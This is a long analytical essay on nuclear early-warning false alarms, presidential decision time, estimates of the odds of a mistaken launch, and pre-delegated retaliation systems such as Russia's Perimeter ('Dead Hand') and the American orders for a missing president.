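Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that Pacific Command launched the aircraft because someone had called a threat assessment conference. The crew were following the procedure for that type of conference, which applied whatever the participants thought of the warning. The president's airborne command post had also taxied into position for take-off. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to Brown says that a senior watch officer told its crew to hold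 because the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens. Apparently no one gave the Pacific crew a similar order in time.

Sources still disagree about why the duty officer escalated. Hart and Goldwater say he wanted to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous" and asks why, if everyone already thought the data false, he didn't end the matter at the display conference or before it. Brown's memo describes a more ordinary escalation, in which 220 more missiles appeared and the officer then upgraded the conference and asked for NORAD's assessment. Brown's account is compatible with Hart and Goldwater's if the officer wanted a formal verdict that would bind everyone on the line. But NORAD's commander could also end a display conference with a verdict, and doing so would have kept the Pacific aircraft on the ground.

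Sources disagree about the date of the most famous story about these alarms. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Brzezinski told him Odom had woken him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Odom called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* date it to 3 June 1980. The faulty chip seems to explain the figure of 2,200 but not 250, and Gates blamed exercise tapes. He or Brzezinski may have combined the events of two nights.

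### The same fault before and after

The chip had also malfunctioned a week earlier, on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference or alerted any crews, but NORAD's technicians began to investigate.

After the error of 3 June, NORAD installed software to catch it, then restored its computers to that night's configuration to try to reproduce it. The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June. The new software did not stop it, and false messages again reached the other command posts. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the backup centre's showed 2,020 and the Pentagon's showed six.

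SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the Pentagon duty officer opened a display conference within two minutes, NORAD said it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference closed two minutes later. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, recorded that the president's airborne command post had not moved. The officers had much the same false evidence as on 3 June, but they settled the matter at the lowest level and no command post took off. SAC ran its own alert and kept it going for another 13 minutes.

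Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Podvig adds that stray 2s in the missile counts do not fully explain the false reports of 9,000 missiles on 28 May and six on 6 June.

### A new instruction for the bombers

Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors. The NORAD talking paper appears to set the new threshold for alerting crews as either medium or high confidence from NORAD or a detection received directly from the sensors.

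The comparison would have taken very little time. Brown told Carter that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers had known from the beginning that each alarm was probably false. SAC had alerted its crews anyway, because it routinely acted on ambiguous data as a precaution. Under the old instruction, a single display was in effect enough to start engines, even when another display on the same board contradicted it.

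NORAD also changed its routine messages so that they no longer resembled an attack report. It added a screen showing what the other command posts were receiving, and an alarm that went off whenever the system sent out a count of attacking missiles. The command posts kept special voice lines open so that officers could quickly identify a false display.

The senators considered SAC's decision to start the engines "a prudent step". Submarine missiles could arrive within minutes, so bombers had to be ready early to escape. Starting the engines did not lead automatically to an attack mission, which would have needed many further decisions by senior civilian and military leaders. SAC's commander therefore needed the authority to order it. The senators concluded that the equipment had failed but the people had "prevented any irrevocable reaction".

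This argument is sound for an alarm that might be real, but it is weaker for 6 June, when NORAD was deliberately running the configuration that had produced false missile warnings three days earlier. Podvig accepts that the alert was arguably reversible and not escalatory on its own. He still thinks someone at SAC should have hesitated before sounding it again, and he finds the 13-minute delay in ending it hard to justify. His wider criticism is that the checklists rested on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any moment and contained no option for an officer who did not trust the display.

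Repeated precautions may also make people less likely to take warnings seriously. Brown wrote that he was determined not to let false alarms cause someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater also worried that the controllers, who were good at spotting bad data, might not cope with a real attack that began with bad data. They doubted that any checklist could cover every case. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

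### Soviet and Russian alarms

The Soviet Union also planned to check one kind of sensor against another. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a 1972 design in which satellites would detect missiles just after launch and radars would detect them as they approached. Radars at six sites were working together by January 1979, and the satellites went on combat duty in 1982. An alarm passed from the sensor's crew to the warning system's command centre, and then to the General Staff and the political leadership. Far less is publicly known about how officers handled alarms along this route than about the American conferences.

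Podvig argues that, in practice, the system only had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, a narrower purpose than its designers announced. It did not have to detect isolated launches or watch every place a missile might come from, and it never could. This narrower purpose affected how much weight a small alarm should have carried.

The Soviet early-warning satellites were unreliable from the beginning, and only seven of the first thirteen worked for more than 100 days. On 26 September 1983, less than two years after they entered full service, they reported missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at their control station, reported the warning as false. Podvig's history covers the episode only briefly. It says that the software could not cope properly with reflected sunlight and that the system "almost generated a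 serious false alarm", which suggests that the warning did not get far up the chain.

Most of the remaining detail comes from Petrov's own recollections, given years later. He recalled that the system showed five missiles and that he reasoned nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. Podvig repeats this account but qualifies it with "apparently" and warns that the truth is a little more complicated. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though popular retellings present him as the only person who prevented a nuclear launch. His report was one step in a chain, and the officers above him could also wait for the radars, which would have found nothing. His judgement mattered because it stopped the alarm early, but nobody can say what those officers would have done if he had reported it as real.

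The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports on a secret American review from 1990, which found that Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking decisive superiority, possibly in order to strike first. If the warning had reached leaders who believed this, the five missiles could have looked more convincing to them than they did at the control station.

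On 25 January 1995, Russian warning radar raised an alarm over a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the aurora. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The nearest warning radar, at Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula, was one of two that the Soviet Union had built partly to detect missiles fired from the Norwegian Sea. According to Podvig's history, the satellites then in regular service could detect a missile only against the background of space, and the satellites meant to replace them and cover the oceans were still experimental. The radar crew therefore probably had no satellite data for checking a launch from that direction.

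The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal that connects the president to the nuclear command system, for the first time. The 1995 alarm was unusual because, by Yeltsin's account, it reached the head of state, which none of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 did. Activating the briefcase was a reversible step in consultation, and accounts in which Russia was minutes from launching go well beyond Yeltsin's statement. He also had political reasons to look vigilant.

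The Russian system deteriorated further in the 1990s. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* notes that several radars were no longer on Russian territory and most satellites were near the end of their working lives, though Russia later began to modernise the system. Podvig disagreed with the many Western observers who feared that a decaying system would cause a mistaken launch. He argued that the Soviet system had always had gaps and played only a limited part in nuclear operations, so losing more of it was very unlikely to make an error more probable. His argument assumes that officers trust the system less as it gets worse, which he could not show directly.

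### The American procedure today

The fullest public account of the current American procedure is *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), an unofficial timeline by a former missile launch officer. According to Blair, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command, which succeeded SAC in this role, report their confidence as none, medium or high about four minutes after a launch. If it is medium or high, staff notify the president within the next five minutes and bring whichever advisers they can reach into a conference.

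The radars detect the missiles only after that, between ten and fifteen minutes after launch. In Blair's timeline, staff can therefore notify the president on satellite evidence alone, which is earlier than the two-sensor rule described by Saltini and colleagues seems to allow. The medium threshold matches the 1977 White House list, under which medium confidence turned a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference. In 1980, however, NORAD had no confidence in the false data, and the alarm would not reach the president today if NORAD again reported no confidence.

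In 1980, Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those responsible for responding, because each job is hard enough under the pressure of a possible attack. Blair found that, contrary to this advice, Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, had over time become more central to assessing the warning and notifying the president. It may open the emergency conference before the Pentagon does, and its commander normally briefs the president on both the threat and the possible responses. Other advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

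## How many minutes review has, and how likely a mistaken launch is

A president deciding whether to launch on warning has only the time left in the incoming missile's flight after subtracting what the sensors, conferences and launch crews need. In her 1985 thesis, Marsh calculated this decision time and used the same timeline to estimate how often false alarms could lead to the launch of silo-based nuclear missiles, which cannot be recalled once launched. Most later writers estimate a shorter decision time than Marsh did, and her estimate of mistaken launches assumes that false alarms are independent of one another.

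### What is left of a missile's flight

Marsh's timeline starts when a land-based missile leaves its silo. A satellite needs about two minutes to detect the plume and report the missile's origin and heading, and computers take another half minute to label it a threat. A radar picks it up three to seven minutes after that, depending on its path. NORAD's commander then takes half a minute to decide between high and low confidence, so the president has an assessment six to ten minutes after launch.

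The American launch crews need the last few minutes. Marsh allowed three for encoding the order, decoding it, checking that it was real and unlocking the missiles. She thought six more realistic, since people who received a genuine launch order might be too shocked to act quickly. The president has what remains:

time to decide = flight time − time to assessment − time to launch

If a missile flies for 30 minutes and launching a response takes 3, review has 30 − 6 − 3 = 21 minutes when the radar reports early and 30 − 10 − 3 = 17 when it reports late. A missile fired from a submarine off the coast flies for about 12 minutes, so an early radar report leaves 12 − 6 − 3 = 3 minutes for review. A late report, 9.5 minutes after the missile is fired, comes half a minute after the deadline for ordering a response.

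| Attacking missile | Time needed to launch | President's time if radar reports at 5.5 minutes | President's time if radar reports at 9.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based, 30-minute flight | 3 minutes | 21 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Land-based, 30-minute flight | 6 minutes | 18 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Submarine, 12-minute flight | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | None |
| Submarine, 12-minute flight | 6 minutes | None | None |

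Marsh then added the conferences, allowing about a minute for each. She assumed they would run while the radar was still searching, so they changed the totals by only half a minute. A minute is fast compared with the eight minutes NORAD took to become confident that the simulated attack of November 1979 was false. In Marsh's time line for a submarine missile, the deadline comes less than eight minutes after a satellite first detects the missile.

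The submarine figures may also be too pessimistic about detection time. Marsh describes the coastal radars as detecting a submarine missile two to five minutes after launch, but her time line uses the same slower radar interval as for land-based missiles. Detection at five minutes would leave the president three and a half minutes. However, the president could have less time if the submarine came closer to shore or fired on a low, flat path that stays out of the radar's view for longer. Marsh put the possible flight times at 4 to 15 minutes.

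Waiting for the radar therefore takes about three of the president's twenty minutes if the missile is land-based, but it can take all the available time if the missile is launched from a submarine.

### Why later timelines are shorter

In Blair's 2019 timeline, published by the disarmament group Global Zero, the president has about seven minutes to decide how to respond to an attack by land-based missiles. The president has been briefed on the threat and the options by minute 10 and must choose by minute 17. The Pentagon sends the order by minute 20, US missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads may land at minute 27.

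Marsh's best case was 21 minutes, 14 more than Blair's. Blair puts the first impact three minutes earlier and the briefing four minutes later, and allows seven more minutes for the launch. Half of Blair's ten-minute launch is the time the missiles take to leave in sequence, which is not among the steps in Marsh's three-minute launch.

In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Lewis estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. He starts with the missiles' thirty-minute flight and subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way, including ruling out a false alarm, and the time needed to launch. He adds that the president cannot countermand the order if the alarm proves false.

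Blair's timeline gives nearly the same number for a president who insists on radar confirmation, which may not come until minute 15, two minutes before the deadline. The same attack can therefore be described as leaving seven minutes or two, because the seven-minute figure includes time when the president is already deliberating on satellite evidence.

Analysts disagreed about how long the launch procedure took. Analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas, in a study posted by the National Security Archive, allowed 11 minutes for the crews to receive, check and carry out a launch command, and four more for decoding and transmission. Marsh calculated that a 15-minute launch would cut the president's decision time to between 5 and 9 minutes. Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, replied that the crews needed three minutes at most and that the longer figure may have been the standard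 of the late 1960s. In a 1975 RAND report, the missiles were at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

These numbers suggest that the president would have roughly two to twenty minutes to respond to a land-based missile, and perhaps none to respond to one from a nearby submarine. None of them was measured in a real attack, and they are too rough to show whether, for example, a five-minute review would fit.

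They also assume that the president wants to launch the land-based missiles before they can be destroyed. Congress asked for a study of presidential decision time in 2018, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, carried it out. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) defines the decision window by what the United States would lose by waiting. By that definition, the window might last minutes, hours or days, and a president can always decline to launch. Missing the deadline matters less if enough weapons would survive an attack.

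Chambers and colleagues judged American forces highly survivable and thought a president was unlikely to face pressure to launch them before they were destroyed. They still advised keeping the option to do so, because an adversary who expects a prompt response has less reason to strike. They based these judgements on 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises, and described many of their conclusions as subjective. Their study is good evidence of what officials and former officials believe about time pressure, but weaker evidence of how a president would behave under it.

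### One kind of sensor or two

The president can gain minutes by acting on less evidence, launching when one kind of sensor detects an attack (launch on warning) instead of waiting for a second kind to confirm it (launch under attack). Marsh thought the United States had adopted launch under attack.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff treated the two terms as synonyms, but according to the National Security Archive, Strategic Air Command distinguished them. Blair says senior commanders with pre-delegated authority had to wait for confirmation of an attack, and that the command called this delayed response "launch under attack".

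The argument for either policy was that Soviet missiles might become accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. Harold Brown, then a member of the arms-talks delegation and later defence secretary, argued that being able to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make such an attack risky and unattractive, since the silos might be empty when the warheads arrived. Hardening silos or moving missiles to sea could also protect the force, but launching quickly mainly required better sensors and faster procedures.

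Critics inside the government worried about the sensors. Lawrence Lynn, a White House defence analyst in the Nixon years, reported that half the initial alarms from over-the-horizon radar, which bounces signals off the upper atmosphere, were false. He expected the new warning satellites to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. In his 1979 critique, Odom added that a fast American launch would hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

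Under President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning, the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it might do. The aim was to deter without committing to launch on warning, which is coherent because deterrence requires only that the other side think a fast launch possible. But the crews still have to be ready to carry one out, and Blair recalls practising it about a hundred times in two years.

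### Marsh's odds

To estimate the danger of each policy, Marsh needed a rate of false alarms. She counted six threat assessment conferences in six years and used that rate of one a year.

Under launch on warning, one false alarm can be enough to cause a mistaken launch, and the president would face that possibility about once a year. Marsh called a year the shortest average wait for an accidental war, because the false alarm would also have to last long enough, and be convincing enough, for the president to order a launch. Her figure is the rate of opportunities for a mistaken launch and does not include the chance that a president would order one.

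Under launch under attack, a second false alarm from the other kind of sensor has to overlap the first, with at least three minutes left to launch. For a 30-minute flight, the second must therefore begin within 27 minutes. Marsh treated alarms as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive at a constant average rate and that each is independent of the others. If λ is the rate and k the length of the window, the chance that another alarm follows within the window is

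1 − e^(−λk), or approximately λk when the result is small

A year has 525,600 minutes, so with one alarm a year, the chance for each alarm is 27/525,600, or about 0.00005. The average wait for such a pair is therefore 525,600/27, or about 19,500 years.

Some of her simplifications overstate the danger. She counted any two alarms, even from the same kind of sensor. If half came from satellites and half from radars, only half of the pairs would include both kinds, and the wait would double. She also left out the requirement that the two sensors roughly agree on where the missiles came from and where they would land.

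The alarm rate is less certain. Her table covers the seven years from 1977 to 1983, and Odom's note of June 1978 implies at least one more conference that year than the table shows. The two errors cancel, so one a year is a fair average. But all the conferences fell in 1978, 1979 and 1980. At two a year, the wait drops to about 4,900 years, because doubling the rate doubles both the number of first alarms and the chance that a second follows each one.

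Marsh explains that NORAD had changed its procedure and would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm the launch, so the run of zeros after 1980 does not prove that the equipment improved. The number of conferences depends on how officers responded to alarms as well as on how many alarms there were. In 1983 the command posts held no threat assessment conferences but 255 display conferences on possible threats. With 255 in Marsh's formula, two alarms would fall within 27 minutes of each other about three times a year. Most of those alarms were trivial, so this is no better an estimate of danger, but the choice of what to count changes the result from once in 19,500 years to three times a year.

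### What a second sensor cannot rule out

The figure of 19,500 years also depends on the assumption that one false alarm never makes another more likely. The McDonnell Douglas analysts went further and called the chance of matching false alarms on two different systems "infinitesimal". That is reasonable for a sunlit cloud, which may cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite but not on a radar, but less so for a fault in something the two systems share. The National Security Archive notes that NORAD began linking its warning systems into a single network in 1972, and the faulty chip of June 1980 was in equipment that fed several command posts.

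Even a small rate of common failure would make the calculation badly wrong. If one alarm in a thousand had a cause that also produced a matching alarm on the second system, the average wait would fall from 19,500 years to about 950. At one in a hundred, it would fall to about 100 years. Six or seven alarms were too few to establish that the true share was below one in a hundred.

Two sensors also don't help much when a real missile is not part of an attack, because a satellite and a radar should both correctly detect a test missile. According to Hart and Goldwater, the alarm of March 1980 followed an actual Soviet launch, and in October 1979 a radar had detected an actual rocket body. This contradicts Marsh, who wrote that the sensor sites had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. The March 1980 launch also came close to meeting her other condition, a predicted impact on friendly territory.

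In a crisis, the requirement for two sensors may disappear. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) cite Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (the general assessment of whether an attack is likely). Positive signs from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. During a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a single false alarm from satellites or radars could be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

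An alarm is more credible during a crisis, but intelligence that an attack is more likely is not equivalent to a second detection. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, one alarm in a crisis meant a 50% chance of attack, while two independent alarms in calm times meant 91%. A rule that gives intelligence and a second detection one vote each out of three treats these two cases the same. It also turns launch under attack into launch on warning when leaders are most ready to believe the alarm.

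Barrett and colleagues cite similar accounts of Soviet and Russian practice, in which satellite data may matter less once forces are on high alert. According to these accounts, operators can also transmit a missile-attack signal based on radar data alone, though this requires stricter criteria and longer tracking.

China may lack a separate second check for another reason. Richter and Tom found that Chinese researchers are interested in merging data from several sensors into a single verdict. Merging can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and speed up detection, but an officer who sees only the merged result may be unable to tell whether two sensors agreed or one outweighed the other. Their evidence is mostly technical papers, which show what engineers are studying but contain little about the rules for a launch.

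Some weapons may never trigger two kinds of sensor. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a ballistic missile, and Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

### Why the shorter flight looks safer

Marsh's result for submarine missiles shows a different problem with her method. By her measure, a missile that leaves the president almost no time is three times as safe as one that leaves twenty minutes. With a 12-minute flight and a 3-minute launch, the second false alarm must come within 9 minutes. The chance of that is 9/525,600, and the average wait is 58,400 years.

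The formula calculates how often two false alarms coincide, so it gives a lower risk for a 9-minute window than for a 27-minute one, and no risk for a window of zero. That is correct for a president who never launches without a second sensor, since confirmation would always come too late. But Marsh expected that a submarine attack might force the president to decide on low confidence. Her formula does not cover that case, because it assumes the president launches only after a second sensor confirms the attack.

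Her odds therefore support only the claim that coincidence alone will almost never produce a mistaken launch if presidents always insist on two sensors and the sensors fail independently. They are not a reason to prefer short windows, and they leave out the chance that people run out of time to recognise a single false alarm.

### Alarms that outlast the window

Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey modelled the chance that a false alarm leads to accidental war. According to Marsh, they treated every conference called to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that accidental war follows if officers take longer to resolve one than the time available. Under these assumptions, having less time always increases the risk of accidental war.

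Marsh objected that most of these conferences dealt with events well short of what NORAD called a false alarm. Their number had grown partly because the sensors were more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. She also denied that retaliation would be automatic. Both objections are sound, so the model overstates how often an unresolved alarm would end in a launch. They do not refute its central point, because even an ordinary alarm is serious if it takes four minutes to dismiss and the president has only three minutes to decide.

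Barrett and colleagues use a simple formula for this. If the time to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with an average of y minutes, and the window is w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). They took y to be between 1 and 6 minutes, most likely 3.5. For launch on warning, their best guesses for the American window are 20.25 minutes against a land-based missile and 3.25 against a submarine one. The formula then gives these chances:

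| Average time to resolve an alarm | Unresolved after 20.25 minutes | Unresolved after 3.25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 1 in 600 million | 4% |
| 3.5 minutes | 0.3% | 40% |
| 6 minutes | 3% | 58% |

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the exponential shape for mathematical reasons and had little data. It implies that an alarm that has puzzled officers for ten minutes is no harder, and no closer to being resolved, than one that has just begun. The figures for the long window are especially sensitive to this assumption because they depend on the rare alarms that take a long time to resolve. The contrast between the columns is more reliable than any single entry.

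*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986), the published successor to the Sennott–Crissey model, applied this reasoning to a crisis. It concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and that both superpowers expected to be forced into it. It estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would then occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

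A small risk per alarm is enough to reach that figure. At the 1980 rate of 149 possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would produce about 12 alarms. If each had a 5.6% chance of remaining unresolved at the deadline, the chance that at least one did would be 50%. In the table's middle row, the chance per alarm is 0.3% for land-based missiles and 40% for submarine missiles, so the average would reach 5.6% if a modest share of alarms were apparent submarine launches. The 50% is the chance of reaching the deadline with an unresolved alarm. Estimating the chance of war would also require knowing what leaders do at that point.

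### An annual probability

Barrett and colleagues modelled how likely the United States or Russia is to launch by mistake. They assumed launch under attack in calm periods and launch on warning in crises, and combined the rate of alarms, the chance of a crisis, the chance that an alarm reaches the national leader and the chance that the leader launches. Most of these values are unknown, so they gave each a range and sampled from the ranges 10,000 times.

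The average result was a 2% chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year. The median was 0.9%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

A hand calculation for one country in calm times shows how much of this comes from a lack of data. No American threat assessment conference had ever become a missile attack conference. If an event has not happened in n trials, the model gives it an average chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. At two conferences a year over the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, n is 74, so each new conference has a 1 in 76 chance of being the first to reach the president, which makes 2.6% a year. At one conference a year, n is 37, the chance per conference is 1 in 39, and the annual chance is again 2.6%. Halving the number of false alarms barely changes the answer,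 because fewer alarms also provide less evidence that officers handle them well. Barrett and colleagues noticed this effect in their results.

The last step rests on even less evidence. For the chance that a leader launches on a top-level false alarm in calm times, they had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Russia did not launch. The same method turns this case into an average chance of one in three. They had no cases for a crisis, so they assumed that every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Anyone who thinks a president would almost never launch on an alarm in calm times could cut the calm-period estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred without contradicting the record.

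The absence of a nuclear war is a weak check on estimates of its probability. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one justify rejecting only annual probabilities above about 8%. They also compared their median with the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for nuclear war from all causes. The agreement provides less support than it would if the estimates were independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their chance of a crisis partly from Hellman's work. Hellman warns in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to nuclear deterrence.

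Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to their model's specific values than to its ranges and trends. One trend reverses Marsh's ranking of the two kinds of missile. When they gave submarine missiles on both sides the flight times of land-based ones, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

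## Orders to retaliate given in advance

Leaders have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning if they know that their forces will retaliate even if an attack kills the whole government. The Soviet Union, the United States and North Korea have each arranged for nuclear strikes to go ahead without their leaders. The Soviet Union relied mainly on machinery, the United States on secret instructions to commanders, and North Korea on a published law. All these arrangements end in a nuclear strike, which nobody can undo once missiles are in flight, but some of the earlier steps are reversible.

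### What Perimeter does

From the early 1970s, the Soviet Union planned to ride out a nuclear attack and retaliate with the missiles that survived. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that American missiles were not yet accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, and that Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough for leaders to decide before impact. But a strike on Moscow might leave many missiles intact and nobody to order their launch.

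Soviet designers dealt with this by splitting the launch order into stages. In peacetime, the equipment could not physically carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff's command centre called the political and military leaders, who could send a "preliminary command" from their portable terminals. This command opened the channels through which a launch order would travel. Because it did not launch any missiles, leaders could send it on weaker evidence than a launch would need. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could choose not to respond, for example if they thought a single explosion was accidental.

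The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to order the launch, but only if sensors have detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the post has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. The sensors measure radiation, seismic activity and air pressure, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

Perimeter is, strictly, one of the communication systems that carry the launch order, though people often use its name, or "Dead Hand", for this whole arrangement. Its command missiles fly across the country and broadcast the order directly to the silos, where the surviving missiles launch without any action by their crews.

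*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. A radio station in the Moscow military district sent the order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site, which relayed it from space to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan. The second missile flew from its silo to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that the system went on combat duty in 1985 and credits Colonel Valery Yarynich with getting it to work.

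### How automatic it was

These accounts agree that missiles could fire without their crews. They differ on whether a person had to decide to send the order.

Blair, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was fully automated. The equipment registered the break in communications, detected the explosions and put together the launch order. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the system instead passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker, which suggests that the official could refuse. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, places three duty officers in the bunker. Podvig thinks the operators' degree of freedom is unknown.

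The best documentary evidence that the existing Soviet retaliation system was not fully automated is a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, quotes the paper. Belyakov complained that his colleagues were neglecting a proposal for a fully automated system, which leaders would switch on in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". He would have had little reason to complain if the existing system already worked that way.

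The 2006 post concluded that the Soviet Union never built an automatic system. Podvig (2026) qualifies this conclusion in *Is the Dead Hand back?*. He cites Victor Khalin, a retired major-general who worked on a later upgrade and wrote that the system can run in either "automated" mode, with an operator, or "automatic" mode, without one. Podvig adds that this capability already existed in the 1980s, although the Soviet Union did not use the automatic mode then. Most likely, the equipment could send the order without an operator, but Soviet leaders chose not to use it that way.

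Podvig doubts that the choice between a human operator and an automatic link mattered much at this stage. He reasons that an operator deep inside a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does the same job as a wire from the light to the lock. This holds only if the operator always follows the rule, and some people do not. In a case that Podvig takes from Yarynich's book, the command centre of the Soviet missile forces once sent a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division went through the procedures and raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error, which an automatic link would not have done. Raising readiness is reversible, however, and there is no comparable record of how a crew would behave at the last step.

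Podvig is more worried about automation earlier in the process, when officers assess the warning and leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command. Under Belyakov's proposal, leaders would presumably have sent that command when a crisis began, before any sensor had detected a missile. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, caused by an accident or a terrorist, could then have met the two remaining conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting off the leadership. The surviving leaders of an intact government might treat such an explosion as an accident, but an automatic system could do so only if its designers had thought of that possibility.

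According to Podvig, the designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target does not cover a launch that follows every rule but is based on a mistaken belief about who attacked.

### An upgrade or a return

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (September 2026) reported on a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Danish outlet worked with the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center and drew on more than two million Russian procurement documents. Between 2018 and 2024, the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site, and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers.

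The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) includes both the reactivation claim and Podvig's objection to it. Podvig accepts that Russia carried out a major upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated" because, he says, nobody had ever shut the system down. According to a chronology of the site that the Dossier Center found on a poster, construction began in 1982 and was still continuing. Podvig also notes that the bunker is only one of several reserve command posts, some of them airborne.

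Podvig's argument is stronger. Purchases of steel and cable are good evidence of construction, but they cannot show that the bunker was ever dormant or whether its equipment now runs in automatic mode.

The changes in Russia's published nuclear doctrine are clearer than any changes in the systems that would carry it out. Since 2020 Russia has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that Russia's basic plan is probably still to absorb an attack before retaliating.

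### American orders for a missing president

American presidents gave people advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Burr (2001) dates the first decisions to the mid-1950s, when President Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons in air defence; later instructions covered retaliation. The National Security Archive found that presidents were willing to allow almost automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. The 1959 instructions, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, applied chiefly when immediate communication between the president and defence officials had "become impossible" after a nuclear first strike.

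The American arrangement was pre-delegation, because a senior commander judged whether the conditions held. Blair compared it with the Soviet system. The triggers were similar (nuclear explosions at home and silence from the national leadership), but the Americans relied less on technology and spread launch authority more widely.

The instructions also specified what the response would be. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes a declassified record of a White House meeting on 14 October 1968. Until then, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the standing orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country was responsible and even if the attack was accidental or used only conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that this "was dangerous".

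Johnson approved new instructions the next day. Commanders could now order a limited response against the country that had attacked, and they had to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Under the old orders, a commander who correctly judged that the United States was under attack could still have destroyed a country that had no part in the attack.

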